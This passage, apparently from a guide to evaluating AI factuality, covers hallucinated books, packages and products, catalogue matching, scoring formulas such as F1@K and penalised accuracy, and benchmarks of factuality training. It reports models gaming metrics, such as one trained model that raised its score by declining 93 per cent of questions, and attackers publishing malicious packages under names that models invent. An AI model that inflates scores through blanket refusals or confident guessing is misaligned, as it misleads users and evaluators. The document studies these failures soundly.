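1. Does it exist? The judge searches for the title and the maker together.
2. Are the author, date and publisher or manufacturer right?
3. Is the description true? The judge checks its claims against a review or another outside source.
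4. Does it meet the request? The judge compares the item's real properties with the checklist of requirements.

Here is how the verdicts might look for a request for novels set in Lisbon and published since 2000.

| Entry | Exists? | Details right? | Description true? | Meets the request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel N, with everything correct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Novel Q, credited to the wrong writer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
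| Novel R, described as a Lisbon story but set in Porto | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Novel S, correctly dated 1994 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Novel T, which nobody wrote | No | – | – | – |
| Novel U, which the judge can't trace | Not found | – | – | – |

The dashes keep Novel T out of the figures for descriptions, which should measure how accurately a model describes real books.

The first two checks can be hard to separate. The newspaper list credited *Hurricane Season* to Brit Bennett, who wrote no such book. But as Book and Film Globe's *These Aren't the Books You're Looking For* points out, Fernanda Melchor wrote a real novel with that title, so the entry could be a real book with the wrong author or an invented book. The list's description, of family tensions as a hurricane approaches, doesn't fit Melchor's novel, which is about a murder in a Mexican village. Only the title matches, so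 the entry is an invention.

An evaluation can give a considerably different picture of a model if it counts wrong details separately from invented items. In *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026) checked 1,947 references from six versions of ChatGPT and Gemini against PubMed, Web of Science and Google Scholar, and sorted them into six categories, from fully correct to "totally false". Depending on the version and the day, only 10 to 57 per cent of the references were accurate, but no more than 26 per cent were totally false. Many of the others pointed to real papers but had a wrong author or a wrong DOI, the number that permanently identifies a paper. These errors still matter, because changing the last digit of a DOI can lead the reader to a different paper. The two best versions could search the web but still gave many faulty references.

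### Concluding that something does not exist

Librarians now face this problem regularly. 404 Media reports that people asked libraries for the invented books on the newspaper list after it came out. In WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026), Emilia Marcyk, a librarian at Michigan State University, explains that she can't prove an article doesn't exist, but she can work out where a real one would appear and report that it isn't there.

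A book's absence from a catalogue is stronger evidence that the model invented it when the catalogue is more complete. Suppose a model recommends 100 books, ten of them invented. If a search finds 98 per cent of real books, about two of the 90 real books and all ten invented ones will not be found, so about 85 per cent of the books not found are invented. If the search finds only 60 per cent of real books, 36 real ones will not be found, and only about 22 per cent of the books not found are invented. An evaluator can estimate a catalogue's coverage by searching it for books of the same kind that are known to exist.

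| Item | Where a real one should appear | Why a real one might be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Book | National library catalogues, WorldCat, the author's list of works | It is self-published, or the answer translated its title |
| Journal paper | The contents page of the cited issue, PubMed or another index | The answer gives the wrong journal or year |
| Software package | The registry from which programmers install it | Its owner or the registry removed it |
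| Shop or restaurant | Maps and business registers for the town | It has closed or changed its name |
| Archive document | The catalogue of the archive that holds it | Another archive holds it, or nobody has catalogued it |

According to beSpacific's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*, reference librarian Eddie Kristan searches for a book in his own library's catalogue and then in WorldCat, which combines the catalogues of libraries around the world. He becomes suspicious if a supposedly traditional book is in neither. A missing home-made magazine or broadcast would be less suspicious, because libraries often don't catalogue such items. He may then look at self-publishing platforms.

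Unique documents are harder to check because only one archive may hold a particular letter, and its catalogue may be incomplete. Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* reports that the Library of Virginia finds it much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. The Red Cross archives also warn, in ICRC's *Important notice*, that a reference may be untraceable because the citation is incomplete or another institution holds the document.

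Evaluators therefore need a "not found" verdict between "exists" and "invented". A judge should record "invented" only if a real item would almost certainly appear in the catalogues searched, and if the search included alternative spellings and the title in its original language. Direct evidence makes an "invented" verdict safer. The cited pages of a journal may contain a different article, or the supposed author may deny having written the book, as the novelist Min Jin Lee did for "Nightshade Market" on the newspaper list. If the catalogues are incomplete or the entry is too vague to identify one item, the verdict should be "not found".

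Web search results are weak evidence that a recommended item exists. News reports about the supplement mention *Tidewater Dreams* by name, so a judge that only counted search results could mistake it for a real novel.

### Famous papers and obscure ones

Niimi tested GPT-4.1 on 20 topics in computer science and checked each of its 100 recommended papers by hand in Google Scholar. A paper scored 2 if everything was correct, 1 if it existed but some details were wrong, and 0 if it didn't exist. Of the 100 papers, 81 existed. The published averages imply that about 17 of those were fully correct and about 64 had some wrong details. In one typical case, the model gave the title and first author correctly but made up most of the other authors.

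Recommendations were more accurate when the recommended paper had more citations. Niimi split the recommendations at the median of 818 citations. The more cited half averaged 1.245 out of 2, and the less cited half averaged 0.725. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because invented papers have no citations. If Niimi counted them as having zero, all 19 fell into the less cited half. Without them, that half would average about 1.16, close to the more cited half's average.

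A second analysis avoids this problem by leaving out the invented papers. Niimi measured how closely the text of each of the other 81 records resembled the correct reference. Resemblance rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). Above about 1,000 citations, the model reproduced most references almost word for word.

Niimi's explanation is that a highly cited paper appears many times in a model's training data, so the model memorises its details instead of making them up. This is plausible, but the study covers only one model and one field. Pastucha and colleagues found a significant link between citation counts and accuracy only for the oldest version of ChatGPT they tested. But they built every question around a paper with at least 100 citations, which left out obscure papers, where the effect should be strongest.

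A test that covers only famous subjects will probably make a model look more reliable than it is. An evaluator can group the prompts by how well known their subjects are and report the rate of invented items for each group.

### Software packages, where a registry decides

Programmers often build on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. Most Python packages come from a registry called PyPI, and most JavaScript packages come from one called npm. The usual install command fails if the registry has no package with the given name, so it is much easier to check whether a package exists than whether a book does.

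Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, checked the packages named in 576,000 programming answers from 16 models against two registries. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 19.7 per cent of cases the package was in neither registry. The rate was 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open ones. The models invented 205,474 different names.

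Many of these errors recur. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same invented name came back every time for 43 per cent of the prompts, and never for 39 per cent. Checking whether a model repeats an answer would therefore miss many invented packages.

The hard part is working out which package an answer names. For example, Python programs load the package "opencv-python" under the name "cv2". A judge that looked up every loaded name in the registry would wrongly flag correct code. Spracklen and colleagues instead collected names from installation commands and had each model list the packages its program needed.

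*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) shows how much the method of checking names affects the measured rate of invented packages. The study put the same prompts to five newer models and found that 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of package mentions were invented. Earlier versions of the paper, written before Churilov corrected the method, reported 4.6 to 6.1 per cent for the same answers. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the correction reduced the number of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions removed, 189 were correct names for importing real packages, and 51 were packages missing from an outdated list.

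Churilov's revised rule is a good model for other kinds of item. It checks every name in two ways, then repeats both checks at least 12 hours later. A name counts as absent only if all four checks agree, and a server error or a disagreement makes it "unknown". To count as real, a name must have existed when the model wrote its answer, since someone may register an invented name afterwards. This happened to 25 of 2,282 names within about six months.

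Late registration can be dangerous because an attacker can publish harmful code under a name that models often invent, then wait for programmers to install it. At least one of the 25 packages contained such code. Finding a package in the registry therefore shows that it exists, but not that it is safe or works as the answer described.

The new models perform about as well as the best commercial models of 2024. The one open model among them, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8 per cent, so the large gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least for leading models. Small differences between the two studies mean little, because Churilov took names from the code rather than asking the models for package lists. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them.

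### Does a real product suit the request?

A recommended product can be real and still be bad advice. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants a car with at least six seats for no more than US$20,000. A five-seat car clearly fails to meet these requirements, but several minivans may suit the parent equally well.

To test firm requirements, the researchers selected 149 requests from Reddit in which the user specified a transmission type or which wheels the engine should drive. Seven models answered each request three times, giving 3,129 answers. The researchers checked the recommended cars against official records and manufacturers' specifications.

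| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| The evidence shows that the car meets the requirement | 356 |
| The evidence shows that it does not | 34 |
| Unresolved or classified separately | 2,739 |

The last group is large because many cars come in several versions, and answers often don't specify which one. The 34 failures are 1 per cent of all answers but 9 per cent of those with a clear verdict, and neither figure is a reliable failure rate. The researchers present the 34 as a minimum. Half of the failures came from the small Mistral-14B model, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus had none.

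Requirements that are easier to look up give clearer results. For 924 answers about headphones, the researchers checked whether the product had the type of connection the user wanted. They confirmed that it did in 795 cases, found no failures and left 129 unresolved.

Other people's recommendations are an unreliable answer key. The models named a product from the Reddit replies only 15 to 27 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of product. The rest of their advice wasn't necessarily bad, because a typical car request had only five replies. The list of products taken from the replies could also include some that people had mentioned to criticise.

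In a further test, six models compared their own recommended car with one from the replies, without being told the source of either. They saw each pair in both orders and chose the alternative both times in only 1.9 to 6.5 per cent of cases. This supports the idea that a different choice need not be a mistake, though a model may be repeating its own misjudgement. The lowest figure is also misleading because it came from Llama-8B, which chose whichever car was shown first, in both orders, in 26 per cent of its comparisons.

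Another test used only real products, so it measured only whether the models chose products that fit the query. For each shopping query, a model chose among four products, one that people had labelled an exact match and three they had labelled irrelevant. Claude chose the match 73.6 per cent of the time and GPT-5 70.2 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Shortened product titles and wrong labels may explain some of the misses, but the result suggests that checking only whether products exist would leave many poor recommendations undetected.

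Hallak and colleagues also propose 19 types of failure to show where advice goes wrong. For example, a model may correctly record that the user needs six seats but then search for cars with at least five, or it may list a suitable car but recommend another. Both failures lead to an unsuitable recommendation, but fixing the first requires carrying requirements over more reliably, while fixing the second requires choosing better from the list. The automatic checks for these failures are still a prototype, so their counts don't show which failure is most common.

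### Films, local businesses and toys

A shop or streaming service needs recommendations from its own catalogue. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, measured how often four models recommended items outside a given catalogue. The three catalogues contained 62,423 films from MovieLens, 150,346 businesses from Yelp and 890,874 toys and games from Amazon. For about 300 users of each service, a model received a list of the 30 items the user had most recently interacted with and recommended ten more, without access to the catalogue.

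| Share of recommendations outside the catalogue | Films | Businesses | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | 12.9% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Large | 2.0% | 11.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.7% | 38.7% | 61.0% |

The catalogue made a far bigger difference than the model. Ravikumar's explanation, which resembles Niimi's, is that film titles appear all over the web, while the names of most toys rarely appear outside shopping sites. Results within the toy catalogue support this. Ravikumar grouped users by the popularity of a toy they later chose, a choice the models did not see. About 52 per cent of Mistral's recommendations were in the catalogue for users who chose popular toys, compared with 28 per cent for those who chose obscure ones.

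### Matching names to the catalogue

To calculate these rates, Ravikumar had to decide whether each recommended title referred to an item in the catalogue. The simplest method is to require identical text, ignoring differences such as accents. This method found only about half of the recommended items that a person could find in the catalogue, because models often use a different version of a title. For example, a model may write "Se7en" when the catalogue has "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en) (1995)".

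Fuzzy matching accepts titles that are similar enough to one in the catalogue. One common rule, token-set matching, gives a perfect score if one title contains all the words of the other. If the catalogue has a toy called "Wooden Train", this rule also accepts "Wooden Train Station with Crane". Another rule, token-sort matching, puts each title's words in alphabetical order and compares the complete results. It rejects the train station because of the extra words, but it also rejects the real film title "Se7en".

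The third approach uses a language model as the judge. Ravikumar gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each recommended title with eight similar catalogue entries, and the model either chose the entry for the same item or answered that none matched.

To compare these methods, a human annotator labelled 201 recommendations using the same eight entries. Ravikumar calculated each method's net bias, which is the share of titles the method finds in the catalogue minus the share the annotator finds there. A positive net bias means the method accepts too many titles and so understates the share outside the catalogue.

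| Method | F1 | Net bias, films | Net bias, businesses | Net bias, toys | Net bias, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every title | 0.782 | +7.0 points | +35.0 | +52.6 | +35.8 |
| Identical text | 0.656 | −34.9 | −18.8 | −42.3 | −31.3 |
| Token-set matching | 0.857 | +7.0 | +5.0 | +28.2 | +14.4 |
| Token-sort matching | 0.755 | −7.0 | −17.5 | −37.2 | −22.9 |
| Language model | 0.904 | −2.3 | −7.5 | −1.3 | −4.0 |

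Researchers often choose a judge by its F1 score, which penalises wrong acceptances and wrong rejections alike, even though wrong acceptances lower the published share of titles outside the catalogue and wrong rejections raise it. Accepting every title would make that share zero, while token-sort matching would overstate it by 23 points. Their F1 scores are almost the same, with the score for accepting every title slightly higher. F1 happens to rank the language model first, but it doesn't measure how wrong the published share could be.

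That error can be large. Researchers usually run token-set matching against the whole catalogue, which gives it many more chances to find a false match. When run this way on the labelled toys, it classified only about 6 per cent of recommendations as outside the catalogue, compared with 51 per cent according to the annotator's labels.

A method with a low net bias can still get many individual verdicts wrong. The language model wrongly accepted eight titles and wrongly rejected 16. These errors partly cancel out, leaving a net error of eight titles in 201, or 4 percentage points. On toys, its net bias was close to zero, yet 22 per cent of its verdicts were wrong, so it is suitable for estimating the overall rate for toys but not for deciding which toys to remove from a list. On businesses, token-set matching did better than the language model, with a slightly higher F1 score and a smaller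 net bias.

The human labels have weaknesses too. They came from one person, who could see the language model's verdict on the form. The labels also depend on which catalogue entries the annotator sees. In an earlier round, the entries came from one of the matching methods under test. If that method missed the right entry, the annotator never saw it and couldn't record the mistake, so the method appeared to miss nothing. Ravikumar discarded those labels.

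The rates are uncertain because there are only 201 labels. Based on the annotator's verdicts, the share of recommended items outside the catalogue is between 42 and 61 per cent for toys, 8 and 17 per cent for businesses, and 0.6 and 7 per cent for films. A standard formula for correcting a rate for the judge's errors gave some impossible negative rates for films, because only three of the labelled films were outside the catalogue.

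### Absent from the catalogue, but real

Ravikumar calls all recommendations outside the catalogue hallucinations, but many of them may be real. The toy catalogue comes from a 2023 collection of Amazon reviews, so it leaves out newer toys and those sold only elsewhere. The Yelp catalogue covers a limited set of regions, so a model could recommend a real restaurant outside them. The figure of 49 to 61 per cent for toys therefore includes any real toys missing from the catalogue as well as invented ones.

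This difference hardly matters to a shop, because it can't sell a toy it doesn't stock. It matters more to a person who wants gift ideas, because they can buy the toy from another shop if it exists. An evaluator who wants the rate of invention should take a random sample of the items outside the catalogue and look for them in manufacturers' catalogues and other shops. If 60 out of 100 are real, at most about 40 per cent of the items outside the catalogue are invented, and some of those may just be hard to find.

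### Why stated confidence did not help

A shop could discard doubtful recommendations if models' confidence ratings reliably identified them. Ravikumar had each model rate its confidence in every recommendation from 0 to 100. Average ratings ranged only from 67 to 86 across all models and catalogues, while the share of recommended items that were in the catalogue ranged from 39 to 99 per cent. All four models were therefore underconfident about films and overconfident about toys.

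Discarding the recommendations with the lowest ratings barely helped. Ravikumar tried four cut-off levels for each model and catalogue, 48 combinations in all. The best combination lowered the share of recommendations outside the catalogue by 1.65 percentage points, and the typical improvement was 0.02 points. In 18 cases the remaining list was worse than the original.

Ravikumar suggests that the models' confidence ratings reflected how good a recommendation was, not whether the item was in the catalogue. A wooden castle could be a good recommendation for a child even if no such castle exists. When a revised prompt for Yelp referred to the catalogue, the share of Llama's recommendations that were not in it fell from 12.9 to 1.5 per cent. But the new prompt also changed which businesses the model recommended, so the fall doesn't show that its confidence ratings had become more informative.

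Asking a model directly whether an item exists may work better. Spracklen and colleagues gave four models the names of real and invented packages and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the models were right more than 75 per cent of the time, even about names they had invented themselves. The fourth, CodeLlama, accepted most names. An accuracy of 75 per cent still leaves many errors, so asking the model can't replace the search.

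## Turning verdicts into a score

Once a judge has labelled every claim, the evaluator combines the labels into a score for each answer and then for the model. The scoring formula determines how a longer answer, an omission or an "I don't know" affects the score. Changing the formula can therefore change which of two models scores higher, even if every verdict stays the same.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

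Let T be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the evidence supports. Precision is the share of claims with support:

P = S / T

Precision takes no account of how much an answer covers, so a one-line biography with a single supported claim scores 100 per cent. Recall is the share of the facts an answer should contain that it does contain. Most open-ended prompts have no complete list of those facts, so evaluators often set a target number of supported claims, K, instead:

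R = min(1, S / K)

An answer reaches full recall at K supported claims and gains nothing from any beyond that. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 20 of 25 | 30 of 45 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Recall at K = 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1@20 | **0.89** | 0.80 |
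| Recall at K = 40 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| F1@40 | 0.62 | **0.71** |

Answer B has ten more supported claims and ten more unsupported claims than answer A. Their F1@K scores are equal at K = 25. Answer A, which is shorter and more accurate, scores higher when K is below 25, and answer B scores higher when K is above 25.

### What a choice of K assumes

Using a single K sets the same target number of facts for every prompt. A biography of a head of state could easily contain a hundred facts, but the public record of a minor novelist may hold only ten. A model that gives all ten without a mistake has a recall of 0.5 at K = 20 and an F1@20 of only 0.67.

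Like precision, K weights every supported claim equally, and a given target is easier to reach if the extractor splits the text into smaller claims.

Many evaluators derive K, the target number of facts, from the models under test. According to *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026), the usual method sets K to the median number of claims that a group of models produced. The paper calls such targets brittle because the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants, and neither can be inferred from how many claims the models usually make.

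Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested how much the choice of K matters by scoring the same biographies with K set to the median number of claims from each of five groups of models. One group included five versions of a model that writes one-line answers, and its median was 5. Another group was a single model with a median of 29. A small Llama model's F1@K was 0.442 at K = 5 and 0.331 at K = 29. The ranking of the models stayed the same, but someone who found the two scores in separate papers would see a large difference even though the texts were identical.

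It is safer to choose K based on what users need, before seeing any answers, and to publish the score at two or three values of K. If the ranking changes with K, readers can use the value that suits their purpose.

### Measuring what an answer leaves out

Counting supported claims can't show whether an answer left out something important. To check for omissions, the evaluator needs a list of the facts the answer should contain.

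Jafari and colleagues build this list automatically. For each prompt, they retrieve documents from Wikipedia or a web search, have a language model extract facts from them, and merge duplicates. A model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, or how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and add them to get the fact's weight. Importance-weighted recall is the total weight of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total weight of all facts on the list.

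| Fact about Writer P | Relevance | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wrote Novel L | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| She began as a journalist | 4 | 4 | 1.50 |
| She moved to Lisbon in 1999 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |
| She owns two cats | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

An answer with only the first two facts and an answer with only the last two both have an ordinary recall of 50 per cent, but their weighted recalls are 78 and 22 per cent respectively.

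Jafari and colleagues tested six models, all small or from before 2026, on biographies and two sets of general prompts. Weighting facts by importance, they found that the models covered the most important facts more reliably than the full list. They also conclude that the models do much better on precision than on recall, which holds for the biographies and one set of general prompts. On the other set, LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest recall there, 44.4 per cent, and the lowest precision, 28.6 per cent, because it wrote by far the longest answers. GPT-4o-mini came close to that recall with about a third fewer claims and had the highest precision of the six.

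The absolute figures are hard to believe. No model exceeded 14.1 per cent precision on biographies, whereas human checkers for FActScore in 2023 found support for 58 per cent of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies. The retrieved documents were probably too few to support many true claims. The same gaps would distort recall, since a fact that isn't retrieved is missing from the list used to measure it.

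*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes GAMUT, a test from Meta with 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. In one, the user looks at a plate of jollof rice and asks what the dish is, what goes into it and how to prepare it. Each question has a rubric, reviewed by people, with about 15 checks in three tiers. "Answer-critical" checks cover what a correct answer must contain, "valuable" checks cover what improves it, and "context" checks cover background.

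Many questions have no fixed set of correct facts. If a user asks which dishes contain a certain ingredient and the rubric lists seven, no single dish is essential. GAMUT turns this list into one answer-critical check and seven valuable checks. The answer-critical check requires the answer to name at least two of the seven dishes, and each valuable check covers one dish. Where order matters, as in a recipe, GAMUT adds a check for the sequence of steps.

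The judge gives one of four verdicts on each check. An answer can meet it (1 point), partly meet it (0.5), miss it (0) or contradict it (−2). If M, H, O and C are the numbers of checks with each verdict, the score for a tier is

(M + 0.5H − 2C) / (M + H + O + 2C)

An answer scores 0.70 if it meets seven of ten checks and misses the other three. If it contradicts those three instead, its score falls to 1/13, or 0.08. The three tiers count for 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the total.

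| Model | GAMUT score | Checks met | Missed | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 55.2% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 45.3% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8% | 52.1% | 30.5% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 39.5% | 42.0% | 4.5% |

Omissions greatly outnumber contradictions for every model. Claude Opus 4.8 met fewer checks than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored slightly higher, because it contradicted fewer of them and did better on the answer-critical tier. Part of the difficulty is recognising the object in the photograph. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7 per cent when the question named the object.

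Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and rubrics, so the rubrics may favour facts that Gemini models tend to mention. Chen and colleagues got the same ranking when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers, but both judges used the same rubrics, so this rules out only bias in the judge. GAMUT also doesn't replace a precision check, because naming a dish outside the list of seven doesn't change the score, even if the dish is invented.

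### When a model declines to answer

Tests with short factual questions usually grade each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, gives a wrong guess the same score as "I don't know", while a lucky guess earns a point. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this encourages models to guess, a point OpenAI first made in the paper's 2025 version. On SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it got over three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

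Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so a version that admits uncertainty may lose to one that guesses when unsure. Kalai and colleagues reviewed popular tests and found that the vast majority mark answers simply right or wrong. They therefore doubt that more hallucination tests will help while the main tests still reward guessing.

The traditional remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − L(1 − p) points from answering, which is more than 0 only if

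p > L / (1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong load limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when there is no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

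They tested the idea with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. They applied a simple technique for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, the technique reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the scoring rule in the prompt, the technique improved every model's score at every penalty.

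The result at a penalty of 0 is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers changed the technique for that setting so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining. They also did not adjust the score for the extra answers the model had to generate. More strikingly, without the technique, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. They would have done better by declining every question, even though the prompt stated the penalty for a mistake.

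### Current scores with a penalty

The net score on the AA-Omniscience benchmark is the percentage of correct replies minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A grading model marks each reply as correct, partial, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 because the company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones.

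When the test came out in November 2025, frontier models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on a newer version of the test, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis. Scores on the two versions aren't strictly comparable, but most models score lower on the new one, so easier questions can't explain the rise.

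Those two figures imply that Claude Fable 5.2 gives wrong answers to about 12 per cent of the questions, which is more than half of the 21 per cent it fails to answer fully correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates by this measure, at 4 per cent, meaning that they rarely give a wrong answer when they fail to give a fully correct one.

The size of the penalty for wrong answers affects which of these habits scores higher. With a penalty of 3 instead of 1, and the same replies, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 43. A hypothetical model with 60 per cent right and 2 per cent wrong would score 58 with a penalty of 1 and 54 with a penalty of 3, so it would move from behind Claude Fable 5.2 to ahead of it. Artificial Analysis partly avoids choosing a penalty in its overall index of model ability, which counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately,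 at 10 and 5 per cent of the total.

### What carries over to long answers

A model can only decline a short question as a whole, but when it writes a biography, it can also leave out a date it is unsure of, or give the date and say that it may be wrong. The argument about guessing still applies, but whether a score encourages or discourages guessing depends on its formula.

Scoring answers by precision rewards models for saying less. Leaving out any claim less likely to be supported than the rest of the answer raises the expected score. If the evaluator averages precision only over the prompts a model answers, declining difficult prompts raises the score further.

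F1@K encourages guessing until an answer has K supported claims. While S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (T + K), and adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. Answer A scores 0.62 at K = 40, so adding any claim with a chance above 31 per cent would raise its expected score. Ten extra claims, four of them supported, would raise its score to 0.64 but lower its precision from 80 to 69 per cent. Once S reaches K, F1@K gives the same incentive as precision.

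An evaluator can penalise long answers too, by subtracting L points for each unsupported claim. With L = 1, answers A and B tie at 15 points. With L = 3, A scores 5 and B scores −15. But this treats a true claim for which the judge found no evidence as harshly as a false one. Penalising only contradicted claims, as GAMUT does, is fairer when the evidence is thin, but it means a model loses nothing for inventing claims that no source mentions. The evaluator also has to decide how to score hedged claims. If "perhaps in 2008" loses as many points as "in 2008" when the date is wrong, a model gains nothing by admitting doubt.

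### Five training methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues compared five methods for training models to be more factual. Each had reported gains, but with different models, prompts and measures.

- FLAME learns from pairs of answers to factual prompts, in which the better answer is the one with higher precision.
- FactAlign counts an answer as good if its F1@100 is above the model's own average, and also learns from labels on single sentences.
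- KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct short answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, with further points for format and for accurate reasoning.
- FactGRPO rewards S / (1 + T), which is close to precision but slightly higher for longer answers, and adds a small bonus for relevance.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer, adds the estimate to the prompt, and sets the reward accordingly.

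The researchers first tried to repeat each original experiment, but they could not fully reproduce any of the published results. FLAME made biographies more factual, as reported, but also made answers less helpful. FactAlign's published model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than the model it started from, but when the researchers trained a model with the method themselves, its score fell by 2.6 points.

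KnowRL's published model shows how a score can improve through refusals alone. Its accuracy on 500 SimpleQA questions rose from 2.0 to 5.7 per cent because the original measure counted only the questions the model answered. The share it declined rose from 10 to 93 per cent, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. The reward helps to explain this, since it favours declining unless the model's chance of being right exceeds two thirds. In four of the researchers' own training runs, the model ended up declining at least 97 per cent of the time. A run with a lower learning rate, after a preparatory stage of training, avoided this.

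For the common benchmark, the researchers applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B and used VeriScore to check the model's claims against web search results. The table gives average results for 490 biographies. The scores in the last two columns exclude claims that were irrelevant to the prompt.

| Method | Claims per answer | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
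| No extra training | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

FAITH had the highest precision because its training had taught the model to give answers of about three words. The only other significant improvement was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in F1@20, and it disappeared when K rose from 20 to 23. None of the methods significantly improved the model on general factual instructions or on two sets of short questions.

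This is weak evidence that the methods don't work, because the researchers trained each one only once, on a small model and with less compute than the original studies used. FactGRPO, for example, was trained for about a tenth of the published number of steps. The study is more informative about the scores, because it shows how much they change when the answers stay the same.

### How much the evaluation itself moved the scores

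| Choice in the evaluation | Effect on the same answers |
|---|---|
| Filter out irrelevant claims | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general instructions, for methods that write long answers |
| Extract the claims a second time | Fewer than half of the answers get an identical list |
| Take K from a different group of models | F1@K changes by more than 0.1 |
| Check biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web | Precision falls by about 20 points, for methods that write long answers |
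| Use another judge for short answers | Up to a third of the labels change on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions |
| Leave out answers without claims instead of scoring them 0 | FAITH's precision on general instructions rises from 10 to 78 per cent |

By comparison, FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO each changed precision on biographies by less than 1.5 points.

About two fifths of the long answers contained claims that were true but irrelevant. When the prompt asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with FactGRPO admitted that it didn't know him, then explained what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple.

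*Repeated extraction.* The researchers scored one model's answers to 64 prompts twice, and the two F1@100 scores differed by 1.5 points. That is more than half of the 2.7-point gain they measured for FactAlign's published model, although they used more prompts and a paired comparison to measure the gain, which reduces the noise. An evaluator can measure this noise by scoring a sample of answers twice.

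Wikipedia articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that web pages supported. Switching from web pages to Wikipedia also changed the ranking. FactGRPO and FLAME had lower precision than the untrained model with web evidence and higher precision with Wikipedia, and for FactGRPO the difference was significant. This may be because a method can teach a model to keep to the well-known facts that an encyclopedia covers.

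A refusal or a one-word reply contains no claims, so its precision is undefined (0 divided by 0). Scoring it as 0 gives a sensible refusal the same score as a page of errors. If such answers are left out, a model can score well even when it answers only a few prompts properly. Neither rule suits every purpose, so reporting the number of these answers separately is more useful than assigning them a fixed score.

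Amatya and colleagues conclude that evaluation choices affected scores more than the methods did, which is true of the methods' gains but not of all their losses. FAITH and FactGRPO lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 25 and 18 points. Switching to the second judge raised the untrained model's accuracy by only 5 points, and both losses remained large with that judge.

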